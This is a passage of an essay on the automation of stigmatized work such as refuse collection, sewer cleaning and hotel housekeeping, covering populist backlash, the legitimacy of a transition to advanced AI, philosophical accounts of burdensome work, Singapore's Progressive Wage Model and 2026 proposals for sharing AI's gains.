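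The exposure measure deliberately combines people who lost their jobs with people who kept them, so it can't show which group reacted. *The Declining Middle* (Kurer 2020) followed the same people over time and found that support for right-wing populists came from those who felt they were slipping relative to others, mostly semiskilled routine workers in the lower middle class, and not from those who had become poor. An earlier version, using data from Germany, Switzerland and Britain, found that support faded once voters left routine jobs, whether for something better or worse. This suggests the reaction comes mainly from the workers who remain. Kurer compared similar people, but those who left may have differed in ways the data didn't record, such as being more hopeful to begin with.

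Abou-Chadi (2025) argues in *Threats to social status and support for far-right political parties* that far-right voters have something to lose. IFOW, a British research institute, summarizes evidence that people in actual hardship become politically apathetic. A worker whose pay rises 5% while most people's rises 20% has more money but a lower income rank, and *Who Is Left Behind?* finds that this kind of loss drives support for the radical right. In *The Politics of Social Status*, Gidron and Hall studied where people place themselves in society, rather than the prestige of their occupation. They found that people who placed themselves lower were more likely to support populist right parties, and that working-class men are a core part of that support.

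Stigmatized workers fit this pattern only in part. Appalachian coal miners had high pay and pride in their trade to lose. A care aide or hotel cleaner has less status to lose, and a refuse collector who gets a truck with a mechanical arm might gain some. *Dualization and electoral realignment* (Haeusermann 2019) finds that insecure work and unemployment are most common among service workers, who mostly don't vote, while skilled and routine manufacturing workers drive the rise of the populist right. Politicians would therefore hear much less from cleaners whose jobs got worse than from factory workers, and the cleaners' silence would not mean they were content.

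Fear of automation may also cause a reaction before any jobs are automated. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, although layoffs and job postings in exposed occupations had not measurably changed. In Jacobs's survey, people who worked mainly for pay had the bleakest view of AI's political effects overall. But among people who valued work for its purpose, company or status, expecting AI to harm jobs in their own industry was more strongly linked to pessimism about politics. This supports the idea that people react to more than lost income, though pessimistic people may expect the worst from both AI and politics.

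Stanig suspects that union decline partly explains why the reaction to automation took a right-wing form, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*. At the time, he and his co-authors were collecting data on union membership to test this.

### Who keeps the savings

Shao and colleagues asked workers to consider their enjoyment and job security but didn't say who would keep the money the machine saved. A worker who pictures shorter hours at the same pay may answer very differently from one who pictures more tasks for the same pay. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) quotes an analysis by the economist Torsten Slok, who argues that companies are keeping AI's productivity gains. He says wages have grown more slowly in occupations exposed to AI while employment has held steady. Slower wage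 growth could have other causes, such as AI making the work easy enough for more people to do. But workers who believe Slok's explanation have good reason to turn down a tool they would otherwise like.

A survey of refuse drivers could test how much this matters. In the invented crew of three, replacing two loaders paid $18 an hour saves the city $36 an hour before the cost of the truck. Researchers could tell one group of drivers that the city will keep all the savings, tell a second group that $6 an hour of the savings will go into their own pay, and tell a third group nothing about money, then ask all of them whether they want the truck. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method with 2,000 British and American managers, who watched videos about AI's productivity benefits, about its potential to displace workers, or about neither.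 Asking loaders the same questions would matter more, since they would lose their jobs.

Armstrong and colleagues ran a similar experiment within their survey. The prospect of a financial reward made workers more favorable to automation, while the prospect of more input into how employers used the technology had no significant effect. The American hotel workers, by contrast, fought hard for a say over new technology. The difference may be that the survey described a hypothetical promise of input, which is easy for an employer to make and may be worth little to workers, while the hotel workers won contract rights that their union could enforce.

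## What this implies for the legitimacy of a transition to advanced AI

Automation is legitimate in the descriptive sense if people accept it, which surveys and elections show. But people sometimes accept changes that treat them badly and oppose changes that would help them. Delhi's sweepers paid overseers for jobs whose terms few people could defend, and residents of Ahmedabad protested against sewers but later asked to be connected to them. A transition to advanced AI is legitimate in the normative sense if its promoters can justify it to the people it affects, including those it leaves worse off.

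### Results, participation and procedure

Political scientists developed much of the vocabulary for discussing legitimacy in debates about the European Union. Scharpf, a German political scientist, separates output-oriented arguments, which defend a decision by its results, from input-oriented arguments, which defend it by citizens' part in making it. Moravcsik and Sangiovanni write in *On Democracy and "Public Interest" in the EU* that Scharpf bases the EU's legitimacy mainly on results and points out that all advanced democracies delegate some decisions to bodies such as central banks.

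Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds a third standard, "throughput", the quality of the process between the vote and the result. She judges it by efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. In her account, good results can partly make up for little participation, and vice versa. A good process can't make up for poor results or little participation, but a secretive or biased one can discredit both results and participation. The robots in the British hospital pharmacies freed pharmacists to spend more time with patients, but managers had planned the robots for months without involving the assistants who would load them.

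Scharpf also treats legitimacy as relational, meaning that the justification a policy needs depends on what it requires of people. A city that replaces three refuse crews can point to fewer injuries, but a country in which AI took over most paid work would need a much stronger justification, because it would be asking people to give up their main source of income.

### The case for relief

The blog post *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy* (2004) quotes an 1891 essay in which Oscar Wilde called sweeping a slushy street crossing for eight hours in an east wind a disgusting occupation and added, "To sweep it with joy would be appalling." He wanted machines to work the mines and clean the streets. On his view, the pride that workers build through taint management helps them bear work that nobody should have to do. That pride may preserve a manhole worker's self-respect, but it doesn't justify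 sending him into the manhole.

Household appliances are a precedent for automating stigmatized work. In his Carnegie Council lecture *Technology and Social Justice*, the physicist Freeman Dyson recalled that his family employed four full-time servants in 1920s England, although his father was only a schoolteacher. Machines later took over much of the work such servants did, and few people would bring back domestic service to restore the servants' bargaining power.

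The philosopher Jan Kandiyali strengthens the case in *Sharing Burdensome Work*, arguing that harm from work is unjust when it falls on only some people and is avoidable. In a society so poor that everyone must do grueling work to survive, the harm is regrettable but not unjust. Kandiyali proposes avoiding the harm by sharing the work, but a machine could also make it avoidable. A city that can afford a sewer robot and still sends men into the sewers does them an injustice, even if no alternative existed ten years earlier.

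Keeping people in such work for the sake of their leverage would also be wrong. Workers want leverage because it can get them a better life, and a job that kills them defeats that purpose. Their children would inherit both the job and the leverage without having agreed to either.

The relief argument is weaker for jobs that people partly value. *Productive Justice in the ‘Post-Work Future’* accepts that people clearly benefit when machines take over dangerous work and drudgery, but treats care as a harder case. Kandiyali adds that care without human contact would be much poorer, and that somebody has to clean and repair the machines. The argument therefore supports automating particular tasks more clearly than automating whole occupations.

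### Three objections

Wilde himself saw that the gains might go to others. He imagined a man whose machine does the work of 500 people. The man keeps everything it produces, and the 500 go hungry. The usual reply is that the winners can compensate the losers. Suppose a city replaces two loaders, each earning $18 an hour, with a truck that costs an extra $10 an hour. It saves $26 an hour, or $52,000 in a year of 2,000 hours. Each loader is out of work for a year and then earns $3 an hour less for nine years, a total loss of $90,000. The city could repay both in full and still be $340,000 ahead after ten years.

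Economists say that such a change passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers. The loaders can reasonably reply that compensation they never receive doesn't help them. The change is justifiable to them only if the city actually compensates them, and they are most likely to get the city to promise this before the trucks arrive, as TikTok's moderators in Berlin learned too late.

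The stigma may also stay, as it did for many former dirty workers whose later employers offered them less. Defenders of automation can rightly answer that a safe stigmatized job is better than a dangerous one. But Kandiyali treats low pay, the burdens of the work, missing appreciation and low status as separate problems, so solving one may leave the others untouched. If a city promises refuse workers dignity but only gives them a mechanical arm, it has broken its promise, though it has probably prevented some back injuries.

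The remaining objection is that helpers whose only alternative is unemployment will agree to almost any terms, so their consent is weak. But this can't justify leaving things as they are, because their consent to the dirty job was just as weak. In *Justice in the Labor Market* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the philosopher Tom Parr calls his theory of fair labor markets the "empowerment model" and wants it to guide policy on automation.

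A better response is to improve the alternatives before asking, because otherwise workers' staying mainly shows that they need the money. A city could guarantee its loaders their current wage for two years whether they stayed or left. If most of them stayed, that would be good evidence that they valued the job.

### Share it, pay for it or honor it

Michael Walzer devoted a chapter of *Spheres of Justice* (1983) to hard work, which he called a "negative good" because society needs it and nobody wants it. Societies usually give hard work to slaves, migrants or a despised group at home, and Walzer summed this up as "negative people for a negative good". He thought nobody could deserve such work, except perhaps as a punishment, so everyone should be available for some of it. The philosopher Denise Celentano examines the chapter in her doctoral thesis.

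Walzer considered automation, rotation, national service, more free time, higher pay, elected managers and combining hard tasks with other activities. He thought fully carrying out any one of these measures would require an intrusive state. He settled for "partial and symbolic sharing" along with some of the other measures, to break the link between dirty work and disrespect.

Automation greatly reduces the time each person would have to give if everyone shared the work. If the invented city of 90,000 homes and 300 hand collectors had 180,000 adults who all took turns, each would work one 40-hour week every 12 years. If automated trucks left only enough handwork for 30 people, each adult's turn would come once in 120 years. Most people would never do the work, so the scheme would teach the public almost nothing about it. It would make more sense to share the remaining handwork among the drivers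 and managers at the depot, since they give the helpers their orders. Kandiyali warns that compulsory sharing also adds to the supply of labor and could push down pay, so he would combine it with living wages and generous unemployment benefits.

Fair pay becomes harder to set, because the extra pay made up for both filth and contempt, and the machine removes the filth but not always the contempt. Status tends to go to whoever runs the machine. Scottsdale called its drivers skilled equipment operators, but that title does nothing for the helper who picks up sofas. Ownership does more for workers than titles do. Walzer discussed a San Francisco refuse company that its workers owned cooperatively, but members could also pass the hard work to others. Black and Hispanic employees of a similar company in Oakland sued it, alleging that the better jobs and pay went to shareholders of Italian descent.

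Ronald Dworkin, reviewing Walzer's book in The New York Review of Books, objected that Walzer relied on a society's own conventions to settle what is just, which is a serious problem where convention assigns stigmatized work by caste. Celentano doubts Walzer's remedy of putting guest workers on a path to citizenship, because women and racial minorities end up in the worst jobs even when they are citizens. Remote work adds another difficulty, because people who label data in Nairobi for an American company never enter the country whose citizenship might protect them.

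In a later paper, *Labor automation for fair cooperation*, Celentano argues that automation is a chance to make cooperation at work fairer and that machines should help provide meaningful work for all. Hotel managers who applied this idea would choose a toilet-cleaning machine before an app that takes over the housekeeper's planning.

### Recognition

The German philosopher Axel Honneth is more concerned with how work affects people's standing as citizens. According to Jacobin's *A Truly Free Society Demands Workplace Democracy* (2025), he follows Hegel in holding that people are fully free only in a society that recognizes them in their personal lives, in politics and in the economy. In *Labour*, Honneth criticizes John Locke for a definition of labor that included making things but not cooking, cleaning and care. In *The Working Sovereign* (2024), he defines labor as any regular task that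 helps maintain what a society generally wants in its way of life. That definition includes the work of aides who change sheets and moderators who check what a filter has missed.

*Democracy and Fair Labor Conditions* (Honneth, 2023) describes five ways work can undermine people's chances of taking part in democracy, which concern income, free time, self-respect, practice in cooperating with others, and monotony. The lone driver of an automated truck may do better on income but worse on cooperation and monotony. Praise alone would not give that driver recognition. The depot could hold regular meetings where drivers and helpers decide routes together, so that the job still offers some of the practice in cooperation that a crew used to provide.

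If a machine does the whole job, the worker loses a way to earn recognition along with the wage. Honneth rejects a universal basic income, and *The sovereign worker*, an article in a Spanish journal, criticizes him for this. In his defense, a monthly payment doesn't show people that anyone needs what they do. But people also contribute outside paid jobs, such as by looking after relatives, and a basic income would give them more time to do so. Others might still not respect them for it, since unpaid care has brought little respect or money in the past.

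Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) also treats work as more than a source of income. According to a Catholic Stand commentary of the same title, the encyclical's chapter on truth, work and freedom rejects an "anti-human vision" in which a full life means "having more". Leo then reaffirms the value of work and the dignity of the worker in terms familiar from the encyclicals *Rerum Novarum* (1891) and *Laborem Exercens* (1981). The commentator finds this part thin and wants a fuller theology of labor for the age of AI.

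In *Laborem Exercens*, John Paul II held that work gets its value mainly from the person who does it, and only secondarily from the kind of work. A sewer cleaner therefore has the same dignity as a surgeon, and keeps it if a robot takes over the job. This is compatible with Wilde's view that the task is degrading, because a society can respect the cleaner by automating the task and continuing to support the person.

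### Does influence depend on being needed?

Automating stigmatized work may leave people with less political influence. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment (2025)* that even slow progress in AI could cause an existential catastrophe by eroding people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. These systems serve human interests partly because they depend on people as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, companies and governments have less reason to give people what they want. Ordinary competition could be enough to cause this, even if no AI system turns against its makers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks (2025)* describes an economic version, in which people lose their jobs to AI and then can't afford basic necessities.

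Stigmatized workers have often had little influence even when their work was essential. Ahmedabad and Delhi could not function without sweepers, but both cities broke the sweepers' strikes. Nursing homes need aides on every shift and pay them little. Refuse collectors in Memphis did essential work for years before the city would recognize their union. A city can badly need a service without needing any particular worker, so workers gain influence only if they can withhold the service and nobody can quickly replace them. American coal miners met both conditions in 1950.

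One reply is that being needed may be necessary for influence but not sufficient. Delhi's sweepers did win strikes in 1873 and 1876, and Ahmedabad's won a raise in 1946. Another is that replacement by AI differs from replacement by people. A city that brings in sweepers from another town still has to feed and pay them. If AI could do all the work, the pool of human replacements would no longer matter, and workers as a whole would have no labor to withhold.

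Pensioners are a better counterexample. They do little paid work but have great influence in many democracies because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could respond that pensions depend on taxes from people who do work, and that a state which got its revenue from AI might care less about voters. Oil states are a common comparison, since a government funded by oil needs less from its citizens. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that institutions built while people are still needed can survive after they no longer are, though one rich country is weak evidence of how AI would affect others.

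*Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* criticizes the gradual scenarios and points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. But people may interrupt that progress. The voters who moved to the radical right after robots arrived were reacting to a far smaller change than a transition to advanced AI. A backlash could protect people's influence, but it could also give power to politicians who do nothing for cleaners.

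### Singapore's wage ladder for cleaners

Singapore's Progressive Wage Model is meant to raise pay in low-status jobs as productivity grows. It sets a legal minimum for each rung of a job ladder instead of one minimum wage for everybody. According to the Ministry of Manpower's *Progressive Wage Model for the cleaning sector*, cleaners must receive training under a national skills framework, and their minimum pay rises with their skills and responsibilities. A committee of unions, employers and government officials draws up the rules, and a cleaning company must follow them to keep its license.

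Singapore's government introduced the Progressive Wage Model in 2012 and made it mandatory for cleaning in 2015, according to Ng, Ng and Lee (2018). The minimum for a general cleaner was S$1,312 a month in 2022 and was due to reach S$1,570 in 2023 and S$2,420 in 2028, a rise of 84% in six years before inflation, according to Human Resources Online's *Mandated wage increases and enhanced training requirements on the way*. NTUC, the national union federation, says the model now covers nine sectors and occupations and benefits more than 155,000 workers, but that figure does not measure how much more they earn because of it.

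The early estimates of its effect are cautious:

- *Progressive Wage Model ‘is not a magic wand’ (2016)* reports a before-and-after comparison by the economist Hoon Hian Teck. Cleaners' wages grew significantly in the years when the model came in, but a comparison like this can't separate the model from other changes in the labor market.
- In *Ask (2018)*, a column, economists at the National University of Singapore compared employment among cleaners and security guards with employment among kitchen assistants and food preparation workers. The result was consistent with training having made workers more productive, but the estimated effect on employment was not statistically significant.

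The economists also warned that workers may have moved from the comparison group into cleaning. Suppose there are 100 cleaners and 100 kitchen assistants, and five of the assistants become cleaners. There are now 105 cleaners and 95 kitchen assistants, so cleaning seems to have gained ten jobs relative to kitchens, although the total number of jobs hasn't changed.

Ng and colleagues interviewed cleaners, supervisors and managers in the food industry, and found that government, union and employers generally worked together to set wages and conditions. But the National University of Singapore's *Better Working Conditions for Cleaners* (2021), which describes such interviews, reports that employers paid the required wages but often neglected sick leave, breaks and benefits. Cleaners were paid more, but businesses under pressure from high rents cut staff, which left the remaining cleaners overworked.

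A rising minimum wage also makes machines more attractive to employers. If a robot scrubber cost S$2,000 a month for each cleaner it replaced, buying it would save an employer money at the 2028 wage but not at the 2023 wage. The training cleaners receive under the model could prepare them to run the scrubbers, but it doesn't guarantee them those jobs.

By Walzer's standards, the most serious gap is that the rules protect only citizens and permanent residents, so migrant cleaners can do the same work without the wage floor. According to the economists' column, limits on foreign workers also constrain how far employers can replace local staff, so the model's results depend partly on immigration policy. A union represents local cleaners when the wage is set, while migrants have much less influence over the rules that decide who gets the better-paid jobs.

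### Proposals in 2026

Unions, governments and AI companies are offering different things in 2026. The American hotel workers' union is promoting its technology clauses, and India's government is running its scheme for sewer workers. In April OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in growth from AI. It also proposed formal ways for workers to take part in decisions about AI at work.

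| Arrangement | What workers gain | Who decides | Who misses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel union contracts | Notice, training, severance | Union and employer | Hotels without a union |
| Singapore's wage model | Higher minimum pay, training | Unions, employers, government | Migrant cleaners |
| India's sewer scheme | Equipment, insurance, help with machines | Government | Workers that officials have not verified |
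| OpenAI's wealth fund | A share in investment returns | Government | Workers in other countries |

The hotel contracts give workers the strongest say, because the union can take a broken promise to arbitration. They offer less to people who never get hired because a machine does the job. A wealth fund would reach those people and make it easier for a helper to turn down a bad job, since the payment would arrive either way. But it would pay a helper and a lawyer the same amount and would not change how the public treats the helper. OpenAI's suggestion about worker participation would matter more to stigmatized workers if it came with a right to refuse, because companies can easily consult people and then ignore them.

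Data labellers in Nairobi who work for American AI companies would gain nothing from any of these arrangements. A payment to a workers' fund for each item they label would reach them, much as the coal royalty reached miners. The AI company would probably have to pay it, not the contractor that employs them. The fund's income would still shrink as the systems needed fewer labels. Charging for each use of the finished model instead would protect the fund, as charging per ton protected the miners' fund.
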